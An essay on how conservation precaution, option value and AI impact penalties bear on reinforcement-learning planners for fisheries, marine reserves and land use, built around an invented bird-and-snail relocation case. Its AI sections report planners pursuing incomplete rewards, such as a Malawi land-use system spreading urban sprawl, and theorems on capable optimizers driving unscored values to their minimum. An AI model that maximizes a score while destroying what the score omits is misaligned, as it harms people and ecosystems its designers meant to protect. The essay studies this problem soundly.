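# Reversibility, the precautionary principle and impact penalties in conservation interventions

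## What precaution and impact penalties are, with one example island

Conservation managers often have to act without knowing what an intervention will do, and some of the possible results, above all extinction, are permanent. Their field's best-known guidance for this situation is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that lets or requires decision-makers to guard against serious or irreversible harm before anyone has proven that it will occur. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety work on a similar problem, because a system that pursues a goal can damage things the goal leaves out. One remedy they have proposed is an impact penalty, which designers subtract from the system's score when it changes the world or closes off future possibilities while pursuing its goal. Researchers now build AI systems that recommend where to put nature reserves and how many fish to catch.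 Both ideas bear on whether the designers of these systems could use a penalty to curb drastic recommendations without blocking the interventions that species need.

### Where drastic recommendations come from

Many of these systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, usually in a simulation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) explains the terms using a fishery. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, such as the size of the fish stock. An *action* is a choice available in that state, such as setting the year's quota. The *reward* is a number the designer assigns to the result, which in this example is the catch. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action based on what the system observes. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

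When Lapeyrolerie and colleagues gave their trained system the recorded stock sizes of Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014, it set quotas well below the real catches for most of the period and closed the fishery once the stock had fallen far enough. Closing a fishery is drastic, but it may well have been the right recommendation, although nobody can check whether the hake would have recovered. A designer therefore cannot solve the problem by making the system avoid drastic recommendations.

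In *Beyond Expected Value*, Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026) trained a newer planner on data for 583 species to choose marine reserves off New Zealand. It protects 50 map cells at a time until it has used up a budget of 17,000, and its reward compares the ecological value of the cells it has just picked with the average of those still available. In the simulation, 60 species end up critically endangered without protection, and five or six if the trained planner picks the reserves. That is a large gain on the things the reward measures, but anything outside "ecological value" as the designers computed it has no influence on which cells the planner picks.

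How badly this can go depends on what the score leaves out, as a land-use planner for the shore of Lake Malawi shows. Yao (2026), in *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin*, priced each kind of land by the services it provides per hectare and year: $295 for built-up land, $246 for crops, $238 for trees, $184 for rangeland and nothing for bare ground. The system could convert any of these into any other. When those prices were its whole reward, it aggressively expanded the built-up area and produced what Yao calls an unrealistic urban sprawl. The system was following its reward correctly, since built-up land had the highest price and the reward had no term for the effects of sprawl on the landscape. A rule against new buildings and crops beside the water was in force throughout but did not prevent the sprawl. Yao then added rewards for clustering and for trees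 along the shore, which reduced the sprawl, and raised the price of crops by 35 percent to reflect regenerative farming, after which the system mostly created cropland.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. It opens with the example of King Midas, who starved because he asked for gold without mentioning food. In the paper's model, people care about several attributes of the world, the system's score counts only some of them, and all of them compete for limited resources. If the system's optimization settles at some point, every attribute missing from the score is at its minimum there. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts, and score higher, so it would not have settled.

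For a species the minimum is extinction, but the theorem assumes that all attributes compete for resources. An overlooked snail that shares no resource with the species in the score would be unaffected. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also note that driving the missing attributes to their minimum need not be a bad outcome. The result becomes dire under a further condition, roughly that no abundance of the attributes in the score can make up for ever deeper losses in the missing ones.

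An incomplete score becomes more dangerous as the system pursuing it becomes more capable. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which pursuing a fixed score on outcomes leads to catastrophe if the system is highly capable, while random or simple behavior is safe. Extreme outcomes are hard to bring about, so an incompetent system rarely reaches them. To make the score safe, the designer would have to specify an impractical amount of information about what people want. Their argument concerns systems far more capable than a reserve planner, but a planner that searches more thoroughly will also find more of the plans that look good only because the score is incomplete.

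In AI research, a side effect is a change that the stated goal neither asks for nor forbids. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so the system may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage on its task. Designers can forbid the disruptions they think of, but they are unlikely to think of all of them. Researchers have since raised the same concern about AI agents that operate software, as in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026).

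Conservation planners only advise, and Amodei and colleagues observe that systems that merely output recommendations usually have limited potential for harm. Quintero Ossa and colleagues, for example, intend their planner to inform human decision-makers. A reviewer would surely notice a plan to build over a lakeshore, but it is much easier to approve a plan without noticing that it harms an invertebrate few people have ever looked for.

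### Precaution, option value and reversible management

Conservationists were dealing with incomplete knowledge long before anyone automated the advice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* summarizes precaution as "better safe than sorry" and finds that most versions of the principle include uncertainty, harm and a protective action. Regulators had often waited for proof of a causal link, such as the one between asbestos and lung disease, and by the time they had it, the harm had already occurred. Cooney (2004), in *The Precautionary Principle in Biodiversity Conservation and Natural Resource Management*, makes the same point about wildlife: managers who wait for certainty may be unable to prevent the harm, or unable to afford to.

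Option value is a reason to keep a species whose use nobody knows. *Conserving avian evolutionary history can effectively safeguard future benefits for people* defines it as the value of keeping open benefits that are unknown or unexploited today, and mentions insect-eating birds that turned out to raise coffee yields by controlling pests. Usage varies. According to *Assessing the utility of conserving evolutionary history*, some authors count only the uses that people already know of, while others include those still to be discovered. The wider sense is the relevant one for impact penalties, because it gives worth to a possibility as such, before anyone can say what it is good for. (Economists have a narrower relative, quasi-option value, for the gain from keeping a choice open while information comes in.)

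Reversible management means preferring interventions that managers can undo. The American forester Aldo Leopold wrote the best-known statement of this idea: "To keep every cog and wheel is the first precaution of intelligent tinkering." WIST, an online collection of quotations, traces the line to his *Round River* (1953). Someone who takes a machine apart and keeps all the pieces can still put it back together. Similarly, managers can pull down a fence or recapture a small released flock, but they cannot restore a lost species. Reversibility is also part of the philosopher Resnik's version of precaution, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. In his version, the seriousness of a threat depends partly on whether people could undo the damage.

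### Charging a system for what it changes

An impact penalty turns this caution into arithmetic. Amodei and colleagues sketched the idea in 2016 under the name "impact regularizer": give the system a preference for reaching its goal with few side effects, or a limited budget of impact to spend. The form now in common use comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They assume that the system always has a "do nothing" action available, one with the same effect as switching the system off for that step. This gives meaning to the question of what would have happened without it. At each step the system then receives

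$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the ordinary reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The action leads to state $s_{t+1}$, which the designer compares with a baseline state, $s'_{t+1}$. One natural baseline is the state that doing nothing would have produced. The deviation measure $d$ turns the difference between the two states into a number. The formula multiplies this number by the penalty weight β, which sets how much deviation counts against the goal, and subtracts the result from the reward.

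Each part leaves the designer a choice. For the deviation measure, Krakovna and colleagues favor relative reachability, which averages how much harder every state has become to reach, while a rival method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), tracks how well the system could pursue a set of other goals. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that besides a default world and a measure of impact, the system needs a model that predicts what its actions will do, a requirement the formula leaves implicit. The penalty applies only to harm that this model predicts, and only to changes in things that the description of the state includes. The designer can leave the snail out of the reward and never has to decide what a snail is worth, but somebody must include the snail in the description of the state.

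Subtracting a penalty is more complicated than banning irreversible actions, but a ban would also block the irreversible actions people want. Krakovna and colleagues show this with two examples. In one, a robot has to cross a room quickly and a vase stands in the shortest path. In the other, a robot has to make an omelette. By default, the first robot breaks the vase and the second breaks eggs. Both actions are irreversible, but people want only the eggs broken. A flat ban on making the starting state unreachable would save the vase but also rule out the omelette.

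A penalty can prevent the broken vase while still allowing the broken eggs. Suppose the shortcut through the vase saves time worth 1, the omelette is worth 50, and the deviation measure is 1 for either kind of breakage. If β is between 1 and 50, the first robot walks around the vase and the second makes the omelette. If β is below 1, the first robot breaks the vase, and if β is above 50, the second robot leaves the eggs whole.

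The method works here because the robot gains far less reward from the unwanted damage than from the wanted damage. The penalty does not distinguish between damage people mind and damage they accept. If smashing the vase earned 60, the robot would smash it at every penalty weight that still permits the omelette. The penalty is meant for harms that nobody has listed. Bans are still useful where designers know exactly what the system must avoid, as Krakovna and colleagues accept, and both of the planners above contain one. The New Zealand system cannot exceed its budget of protected cells, and the Malawi system cannot put new crops or buildings beside the water.

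### A bird, a snail and two islands

In conservation, an action that does damage can still earn the full reward. In an invented example, a bird is dying out on its home island. Managers could move it to a refuge island where it has never lived, which conservationists call managed relocation, but the bird may wipe out a snail native to the refuge.

The example has eight states, because the bird can be at home, on the refuge, on both islands or extinct, and the snail can be present or extinct. Managers can move or remove a living species, but they cannot recreate an extinct one. Today the bird is at home and the snail is present, so all eight states are still possible, in the sense only that managers could bring them about. Managers would not want some of these states, such as the extinction of both species, and others might not last, such as one where the bird is put back on the island where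 it was failing.

A harmless rescue leaves all eight situations open, since both species are alive and managers can still take the bird back. A rescue that destroys the snail leaves four, one for each possible situation of the bird. If the bird dies out at home while the snail lives on, two remain, one with the snail present and one with it extinct.

In this example, a living bird is worth 1 and losing the snail is worth −3. These values are arbitrary, chosen so that rescuing the bird is a success if the snail survives and a mistake if it doesn't. The system's reward depends only on the bird.

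| Outcome | Arrangements still possible | Value to people | System's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless rescue | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Rescue that destroys the snail | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Bird dies out, snail survives | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the bird is certain to survive if moved and certain to be lost if left. The system then always recommends the move, because it scores moving the bird 1 and doing nothing 0, whatever happens to the snail. For people who hold the values in the table, the move is worth 1 − 3*p* on average, where *p* is the probability that the snail dies, so it beats doing nothing only while *p* is below one third. If the snail is almost certain to survive, the system's advice is good, and a penalty that blocked the move would lose the bird species. The system gives the same advice when the snail is almost certain to die, even though these people consider losing the snail far worse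 than losing the bird.

Counting arrangements does take the snail into account, since its loss halves the number still possible. But the counts rank the two bad outcomes in the opposite order from people's values. The destructive rescue leaves four arrangements possible, against two when the bird dies out, yet people value it lower, at −2 against 0. Losing the bird rules out more arrangements because the bird can live on two islands and the snail on only one, even though in this example people would miss the snail three times as much.

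## Decide which way the precautionary principle points

Moving the bird may wipe out the snail, but the bird will be lost if it stays where it is. Both losses would be permanent, so a manager who turns to the precautionary principle has to know which loss the principle covers. Its two best-known versions differ on this.

### Rio and Wingspread

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, applies where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Governments may not then cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for delaying cost-effective action against environmental degradation. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference. Under this version, people should take precautions when an activity threatens human health or the environment,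 "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". Whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. The process of applying the principle must be open and democratic and must examine every alternative, "including no action".

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces both texts. It also describes the philosopher Steel's "tripod", which splits any precautionary principle into a threat, a state of knowledge and a remedy.

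| | Rio Principle 15 | Wingspread statement |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any harm to health or the environment that an activity may cause |
| State of knowledge | Anything short of full scientific certainty | Some causal links still unproven |
| Remedy | Cost-effective measures, with no delay on grounds of uncertainty alone | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the activity's proponent |

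Suppose a manager proposes to move the bird. Extinction is irreversible damage and relocation is a measure against it, so under Rio an opponent cannot delay the move merely because nobody has proved that the bird will die out at home. The opponent may still object that the move is too expensive or would not work. But the people in charge of the refuge island can appeal to the same sentence. For them the threat is to the snail, the measure is a ban on bringing in the bird, and nobody may delay the ban merely because the danger is unproven. Rio contains no rule for deciding whether a relocation is the threat or the measure.

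The Wingspread Statement puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, which mostly favors waiting. Releasing a bird is an activity and leaving it alone is not, so the manager who wants to move it must produce evidence that the snail will be safe, while a colleague who wants to wait has nothing to prove. An honest assessment of "no action" would show that the bird is dying out, but the manager would still bear the burden of proof.

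The weight of that burden depends on the standard of proof. The encyclopedia says the proponent is usually expected to show safety up to some threshold, and that critics are mistaken when they assume, as they often have, that the proponent must prove it with absolute certainty, which would stop almost everything. It also reports a proposal by Arcuri to divide the burden between the two parties, partly because having to prove something gives people a reason to investigate it. On the island, the manager who wants to move the bird would have to investigate what it eats, and the one who wants to wait would have to estimate how long it has left.

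### The dispute over managed relocation

Conservation biologists argued about a real version of this in 2009. In *Assisted colonization is not a viable conservation strategy*, Ricciardi and Simberloff argued that nobody can predict the effects of managed relocation, which they call assisted colonization, well enough to do it responsibly. Wildlife managers once released American red squirrels in Newfoundland as food for the pine marten, a declining predator. The squirrels ate the spruce cones that a bird called the Newfoundland red crossbill depended on, and nearly wiped out the crossbill. In Flathead Lake, Montana, managers added a shrimp to feed kokanee salmon, but the shrimp spent the day on the lake bottom, out of the salmon's reach, and competed with them for food. The salmon population crashed, and so did the population of eagles that ate them.

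Ricciardi and Simberloff also compiled records of 204 translocations of 152 mammal species. Moves within a continent did less damage than moves between continents or to remote islands, but at least 15 percent of the species moved within a continent harmed native populations. For freshwater fish in California and the Great Lakes, invaders from the same continent were about as harmful as those from elsewhere.

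A species that is rare in its native range can also become a pest elsewhere. The singida tilapia is critically endangered in Lake Victoria but a pest in some African reservoirs where people have introduced it. Harm can also take decades to appear. Biologists considered a Japanese smelt harmless for 35 years after its introduction to California, until it turned up in an estuary and began to interbreed with the endangered delta smelt.

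Given this record, Ricciardi and Simberloff call relocation "ecological roulette" and conclude that the precautionary principle should probably rule it out. They would rather improve captive breeding, restore habitat and reduce the pressures on species, climate change above all. They also worry that talk of relocation will encourage well-meaning amateurs to move species themselves. One group, the Torreya Guardians, was already planting an endangered Florida conifer across the eastern United States.

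One objection is that extinction through inaction is irreversible too. Ricciardi and Simberloff themselves cite a 2007 paper by McLachlan, Hellmann and Schwartz for the claim that rejecting relocation would greatly increase the threat of extinction from climate change. Sax, Smith and Thompson (2009), in *Managed relocation*, replied to Ricciardi and Simberloff's article in a letter to the journal that published it, saying that relocation needed a nuanced evaluation. Fazey and Fischer (2009), in *Assisted colonization is a techno-fix*, agreed with the original article that the credibility given to such schemes was worrying and might make policymakers too optimistic.

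In 2004 Schwartz had argued against moving the same Florida conifer, according to a chronology by Barlow (2008), *Assisted Migration or Assisted Colonization*. Barlow, who founded the Torreya Guardians, argued the other side. The chronology also quotes the 2007 paper, in which Schwartz and his co-authors suggested that biologists who study rare local species may be more willing to accept relocation than ecologists who study invasions. If so, part of the disagreement comes from the different kinds of extinction the two groups have studied.

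Ricciardi and Simberloff anticipate the objection that inaction can also lead to extinction. Advocates of moving species wanted to weigh the risks of doing so against those of extinction and ecosystem loss, and Ricciardi and Simberloff answer that introductions pose those same risks. That is true, but it shows only that either course can end in extinction. They also grant that nobody can yet quantify the chance that climate change will eliminate a given species or that a relocated species will harm others, and they say that comparing "two such illusory numbers" would give a false sense of certainty. But if both numbers are unknown, ignorance is a reason to leave the species where it is only if those who want to move it must supply a number and those who want to wait need not, which is the Wingspread burden of proof.

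Their better argument is the size of the possible loss. The Nile perch, deliberately introduced to Lake Victoria, contributed to the disappearance of nearly 200 fish species found nowhere else. A disastrous introduction can eliminate many more species than the one lost when a rescue fails. This is a good reason to demand more evidence before a move, especially to a lake or island full of unique species. It doesn't justify a general ban, because far less could be lost at some destinations.

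A working group formed in 2008 tried to replace the general question with case-by-case evaluation. Richardson and colleagues (2009), in *Multidimensional evaluation of managed relocation*, rejected a single decision tree with relocation as the last resort. They sorted the considerations into four classes: effects on the species at risk, effects on everything else, whether the move is feasible, and whether people would accept it. Their tool shows the uncertainty in each class and lets people with different values see where they disagree. On the island, the evaluation would include both the bird's likely extinction and the danger to the snail, and neither side would start with the burden of proof.

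*Managed Relocation* (2012), by Schwartz, Hellmann, McLachlan, Sax, Thompson and 27 others, extended the work to regulation and ethics. The tool doesn't produce a decision, because people still have to judge how much of one thing is worth how much of another. Research on that comparison continues, for example in *Ecological Risk–Benefit Analysis for Assisted Colonization* (2025), which describes relocation as one of the few options left for some species.

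### Whether a strong principle forbids everything

In *Precautions & nature*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strongest forms of the precautionary principle are incoherent. The version he attacks requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. Every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some such risk, so this version forbids them all. The philosopher Manson raised a similar problem for catastrophes. If the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require a remedy, it is also enough to forbid the remedy if the remedy could conceivably cause a catastrophe of its own.

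A precautionary rule that the philosopher Peterson formulated in 2003 rules out every option with any chance of an outcome below some floor. On the island, leaving the bird is worth 0, and moving it is worth 1 if the snail survives and −2 if it does not. With a floor of −1, the rule excludes moving the bird, even if the chance of losing the snail is one in a million. With a floor of 0.5, which treats the loss of either species as unacceptable, it excludes both options. Peterson later claimed to prove that every serious version of the principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice.

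Defenders of the principle have answers to both arguments. According to the encyclopedia, Randall points out that Sunstein's argument assumes that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. But most versions apply only to severe threats, and histories of past regulatory failures suggest that the two risks are usually far from equal. Randall also objects that Peterson's proof assumes a full list of outcomes and some idea of their relative likelihood, while the principle is meant for situations where people lack these.

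Randall's reply to Sunstein works well for asbestos, where regulation cost money but delay killed people. It works less well for managed relocation. Extinction is severe by any standard, so a severity threshold excludes neither the threat from moving a species nor the threat from leaving it in place, and the parties dispute whether those risks are equal.

Some critics would give up the principle altogether. *Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology*, a partisan paper in a dispute among ecologists, quotes Newman and colleagues, who find precaution useful as a slogan but no substitute for cost–benefit analysis or ecological risk assessment. But such an analysis needs numbers that, according to Ricciardi and Simberloff, don't exist.

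### Narrower versions

Gardiner, another philosopher, defends a limited version of the principle based on *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin would be absurdly cautious if applied to every decision, so Gardiner allows it only under four conditions. Decision-makers must have little or no idea of the probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, the options they reject must have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats must be realistic. Buying insurance fits these conditions, because it guarantees that the buyer loses only a modest premium, while going uninsured could lead to ruin.

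The island case doesn't meet Gardiner's conditions. Maximin recommends leaving the bird, since the worst outcome of leaving is 0 and the worst outcome of moving is −2. But the minimum it guarantees is the bird's extinction, and anyone considering a rescue cares a great deal about doing better than that. Gardiner's principle therefore doesn't apply here, and it avoids Sunstein's contradiction only because it gives no advice.

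Other rules do give an answer in such cases, but their answers conflict. The philosopher Hansson gives the example of a lake that seems to be dying. Managers can add iron acetate or do nothing. The treatment harms land animals that drink the water. Hansson scores this harm at 5 and the death of the lake at 12. Scientists hold three different opinions about what will happen.

| | Only treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers by itself | Lake dies regardless |
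|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing because its worst result is −12, compared with −17 for adding the chemical. *Minimax regret* measures how far each option falls short of the best choice in the same column, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Adding the chemical can fall short by at most 5 and doing nothing by as much as 7, so this rule recommends adding the chemical. Hansson regards maximin as the precautionary choice. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits that caution gives up. Managers could therefore use the same numbers to defend either treating the lake or leaving it alone as the cautious choice.

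Steel tries to prevent contradictions directly. Decision-makers first choose a safety target and count any failure to meet it as harm. They then choose the least demanding standard of evidence at which the resulting principle does not rule out its own remedies, a requirement Steel calls *consistency*. Among the remedies that pass, they choose the cheapest, which he calls *efficiency*.

Suppose the target on the island is to lose no species. If any conceivable threat counts as enough evidence, the principle requires managers both to move the bird to protect it and to keep it away to protect the snail. These requirements conflict, so this version of the principle fails. Managers therefore need a higher standard of evidence, such as documented declines or known predation. If the bird's decline at home is well documented and the danger to the snail is a guess, only the threat to the bird meets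 that standard, and the principle supports the move. If surveys show that the bird eats similar snails wherever it finds them, both threats meet the standard. Managers then need a different remedy, such as captive breeding, or a less ambitious target.

Steel's version is the most useful of the replies for managed relocation, because it applies the same standard of evidence to the risks of moving a species and the risks of waiting. But raising the standard until only one threat remains gives more weight to whichever harm scientists have studied more, and they are likely to know more about a declining bird than about an obscure snail on an island the bird has never reached. Steel's version could then approve moving the bird mainly because nobody had studied the snail.

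### What IUCN advises

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation organizations, has tried to turn the principle into practical advice. In a 2004 IUCN paper, Cooney described the principle as widely accepted but contested in meaning and inconsistently applied. *Biodiversity and the precautionary principle* (2005) describes precaution as "acting to avoid serious or irreversible environmental harm", which could mean stopping a project or starting a rescue.

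Under the guidelines that IUCN's Council approved in 2007, decision-makers should identify the available options, assess the likely consequences of both action and inaction, and choose measures in proportion to the threat. This rules out treating inaction as safe by default, but it leaves open how much weight to give each consequence.

IUCN's members faced that question again at their October 2025 congress in Abu Dhabi when they debated synthetic biology, which includes altering the genes of wild species. Supporters of a moratorium appealed to precaution because a released gene might spread and be impossible to remove. Opponents argued that it could also be reckless to give up a tool that might save species from disease or invasive predators. The members narrowly rejected the moratorium and adopted a policy under which decision-makers assess each proposal separately.

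### What the designer has to settle

Anyone designing an impact penalty for conservation advice has to settle these questions in advance, because the formula requires numbers. The designer must first decide which harms count. A penalty that covers only extinctions would not have covered what happened in Flathead Lake, since neither the salmon nor the eagles died out as species. A penalty that covers every decline in a native population would apply to a large share of introductions and probably to many ordinary management actions. Rio's principle covers damage that is serious *or* irreversible, so a penalty that counts only permanent losses is narrower than Rio's principle.

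People also disagree about whose losses matter. *Clarifying ethical stances in conservation* (Latombe, Arbieu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between people who value species and ecosystems for their own sake and people who value individual conscious animals. The first group could care a great deal about a snail species that hardly matters to the second.

The standard of evidence matters just as much. Let *p* again be the chance that moving the bird destroys the snail, and let *q* be the chance that the bird dies out if left alone. With the values from the example, and assuming that a moved bird is sure to survive, the move is better when 3*p* < *q*. Toxicologists often build in a safety margin by dividing the dose that seems safe in animals by 100. A cautious designer might similarly double the estimated risk to the snail, so that the move must satisfy 6*p* < *q*. This has the same effect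 as deciding that the snail matters twice as much. Doubling both risks leaves the advice unchanged, provided both are below one half, since a probability can't exceed 1.

The remaining question is whether harm from inaction counts as much as harm from action. Latombe and colleagues explore it with a conservation version of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway tram by diverting it toward one. In their version, a lake is drying out, and a large beaver population will die unless managers divert a river, which would kill a smaller population elsewhere. Someone who judges actions only by their results would divert the river, while someone who believes in a duty not to kill might refuse. Someone who accepts harm as a side effect of doing good, but not as the means to it, could accept the diversion because the smaller population's deaths do nothing to save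 the larger one. Latombe and colleagues do not say which view is right, and a designer can't infer the answer from ecological data.

Copying the answer from current practice would also be unsafe. *Perceived Barriers to the Use of Assisted Colonization for Climate Sensitive Species* reports interviews about relocating species in Hawaii, in which 18 participants named institutional resistance as an obstacle. One said people lose their jobs if a bird dies on their watch but, as far as they could tell, no one loses a job over an extinction. Managers with those incentives would avoid risky rescues even if they believed both kinds of harm were equally bad. A system that learned from their past decisions could pick up the same bias.

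The designer could set the ratio openly, so that harm from acting counts *m* times as much as harm from inaction. The move then passes only when 3*mp* is less than *q*. For a bird certain to die out at home, the highest acceptable risk to the snail is one in three when *m* is 1, and one in thirty when *m* is 10. But the choice of baseline can also determine how the two harms are weighed, without anyone discussing it. If the penalty compares every result with what would have happened had the system done nothing, letting the bird die out incurs no penalty.

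## Work out what waiting is worth

So far, the island's managers have had to choose between moving the bird and leaving it. They may also be able to spend a year finding out whether the bird would destroy the snail before deciding. The gain from waiting to find out is called the quasi-option value.

Suppose the bird is certain to die out eventually if nobody moves it, and there is a 10 percent chance that it would destroy the snail if moved. A living bird is still worth 1 and losing the snail −3, so moving the bird now is worth 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7 on average. Suppose also that a year of study would settle whether the snail is safe, and that the bird is sure to survive the year. Nine times in ten, the study shows that the snail is safe, and the managers move the bird and get 1. One time in ten, it shows that the snail would die, and they leave the bird and get 0. Studying first is therefore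 worth 0.9 on average, and the quasi-option value is 0.2. All of this gain comes from the one case in ten where the managers get 0 instead of the −2 they would have got by moving the bird at once.

### The two-period model

The idea comes from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and from a similar analysis that the economist Claude Henry published the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the clearest derivation. A planner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a piece of wild land. Let $d_1$ be 1 if the planner develops it in the first period and 0 if not, and define $d_2$ the same way for the second period. Development is permanent, so a planner who develops in the first period has no decision to make in the second.

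The first-period benefit is $B_1(d_1)$. The second-period benefit is $B_2(d_1 + d_2, \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for whatever the planner doesn't yet know, such as whether the land contains a valuable plant. The planner learns $\theta$ at the start of the second period. Preserving the land at first, and then choosing with that knowledge, is worth

$$\hat{V}(0) = B_1(0) + E[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\, B_2(1,\theta)\}]$$

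Here $E$ means the average over the possible values of $\theta$. A planner who preserves the land but ignores the coming information chooses the second-period use on present expectations, which is worth

$$V^*(0) = B_1(0) + \max\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\, E[B_2(1,\theta)]\}$$

Quasi-option value is the difference between the two:

$$\hat{V}(0) - V^*(0) = E[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\, B_2(1,\theta)\}] - \max\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\, E[B_2(1,\theta)]\}$$

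On the island, "developing" means moving the bird, and $\theta$ is whether the snail would die. Making the best choice for each value of $\theta$ gives an average value of 0.9, while the best single choice averages 0.7.

This difference can't be negative, because a planner can always ignore what they learn and do what they would have done anyway. Whatever $\theta$ turns out to be, the better of the two uses is at least as good as either one, so the average of the better use is at least as high as the larger of the two uses' averages. This is a case of Jensen's inequality.

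The formula also applies to people who don't mind risk, because it only compares averages. Someone happy to take any fair gamble would still prefer an average of 0.9 to one of 0.7.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, applied the model to a wild relative of corn that botanists had found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant is perennial and resists several corn viruses, so breeders might use it to make corn cheaper to grow. Using partly invented figures, they put the expected future benefit of developing the land at $3.111 billion and that of preserving it at $0.763 billion. The quasi-option value was $0.328 billion, so even with this large gap in favor of development, the planner should develop now only if the immediate benefits of developing exceed those of preserving by more than that amount.

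### Other things called option value

Quasi-option value has almost the same name as an older concept in economics, option value. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, traces option value to Burton Weisbrod, who in 1964 described an extra value in keeping a good available when future demand or supply is uncertain. It is the most people would pay in advance to keep the good available, minus the benefit they expect to get from it on average. Option value comes from risk aversion. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on environmental cost–benefit analysis, it can be positive or negative, and calculating it requires some knowledge of people's attitudes to risk. It does not account for learning, so it would not help the managers decide whether to study the snail.

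Knowing the quasi-option value isn't enough to make the decision either. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) gives the exact rule, which is that acting now is best only if its value, compared with never acting, exceeds the quasi-option value plus the *simple option value*. The simple option value is the value of still being able to act later, even if nobody learns anything in the meantime. On the island, moving the bird now rather than never is worth 0.7 − 0 = 0.7. The quasi-option value is 0.2, and the simple option value is also 0.7 because a year's delay does no harm. Waiting is therefore better, since 0.7 is less than 0.2 + 0.7. A manager who compared 0.7 with the quasi-option value alone would wrongly move the bird at once.

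Traeger also corrects Fisher, who had argued that quasi-option value is the same as the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's work on business investment. That option value is the net gain from being able to postpone a decision. In the island example, the two values are equal if the bird is certain to survive the study. If it has a 10 percent chance of dying out before the study ends, the quasi-option value is 0.18, but the net gain from waiting is 0.11.

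### When waiting pays

The result depends heavily on whether the bird survives until the study ends. If it dies out first, the result is 0 whatever the managers have learned.

| Chance that the bird dies out during the study | Value of moving now | Value of studying first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 22% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Waiting is no longer worthwhile once the risk of the bird dying out during the study passes two in nine, or about 22 percent. Field studies often take longer than a year, so a much lower annual risk can exceed this limit. If the bird has a 5 percent chance of dying out each year, four years of study are worthwhile, but five are slightly too many. At 10 percent a year, the limit is two years.

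The allowance also shrinks as the managers become more confident that the snail is safe. If the chance of losing the snail is 1 percent, studying first is a mistake once the bird's risk of dying out during the study passes 2 percent. If the chance is 25 percent, that limit rises to 67 percent.

Information must also arrive and be good enough to change the decision. Suppose the study is right only 80 percent of the time, whether or not the bird is dangerous. A report of danger would raise the chance of losing the snail from 10 percent to 31 percent. That is below the one-third threshold at which moving the bird stops being worthwhile, so the managers would move it anyway and the study is worth nothing. If the study is right 90 percent of the time, a report of danger raises the chance to 50 percent, and the managers would leave the bird where it is. The quasi-option value is then 0.09, less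 than half the value with a perfect study. Graham-Tomasi proves more generally that the prospect of learning has no effect if everything the planner might learn would lead to the same choice.

Sometimes the only way to learn is to act. Fisher and Hanemann assume that research on the wild corn yields the same answer whether or not anyone develops the land. Graham-Tomasi gives the opposite case of oil exploration in a wilderness, where finding out how much oil there is requires some development, and notes that this undermines the argument for waiting. The island could be similar. Managers can study the bird's diet at home, but the only way to find out what it eats on the refuge may be to release some birds there. They might release only a few, but the model allows only full development or none. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the model's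 conclusions need modifying when development can be partial.

Finally, the act has to be harder to undo than the delay. If managers could spot the danger after releasing the bird and remove the bird before the snail died out, moving it now would also be worth 0.9. There would be no reason to wait, and any risk to the bird at home would make waiting worse.

All of these calculations give the snail a value. The system described earlier, whose reward depends only on the bird, would have no reason to wait for a study, because it would move the bird whatever the study found. So quasi-option value can't protect something the designer left out of the score. An impact penalty can, but it applies to lost options whether or not waiting would bring new information. If no study is possible, the managers in this example should move the bird now, but the penalty for moving it would be just as large as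 if a study could give them the answer in a week.

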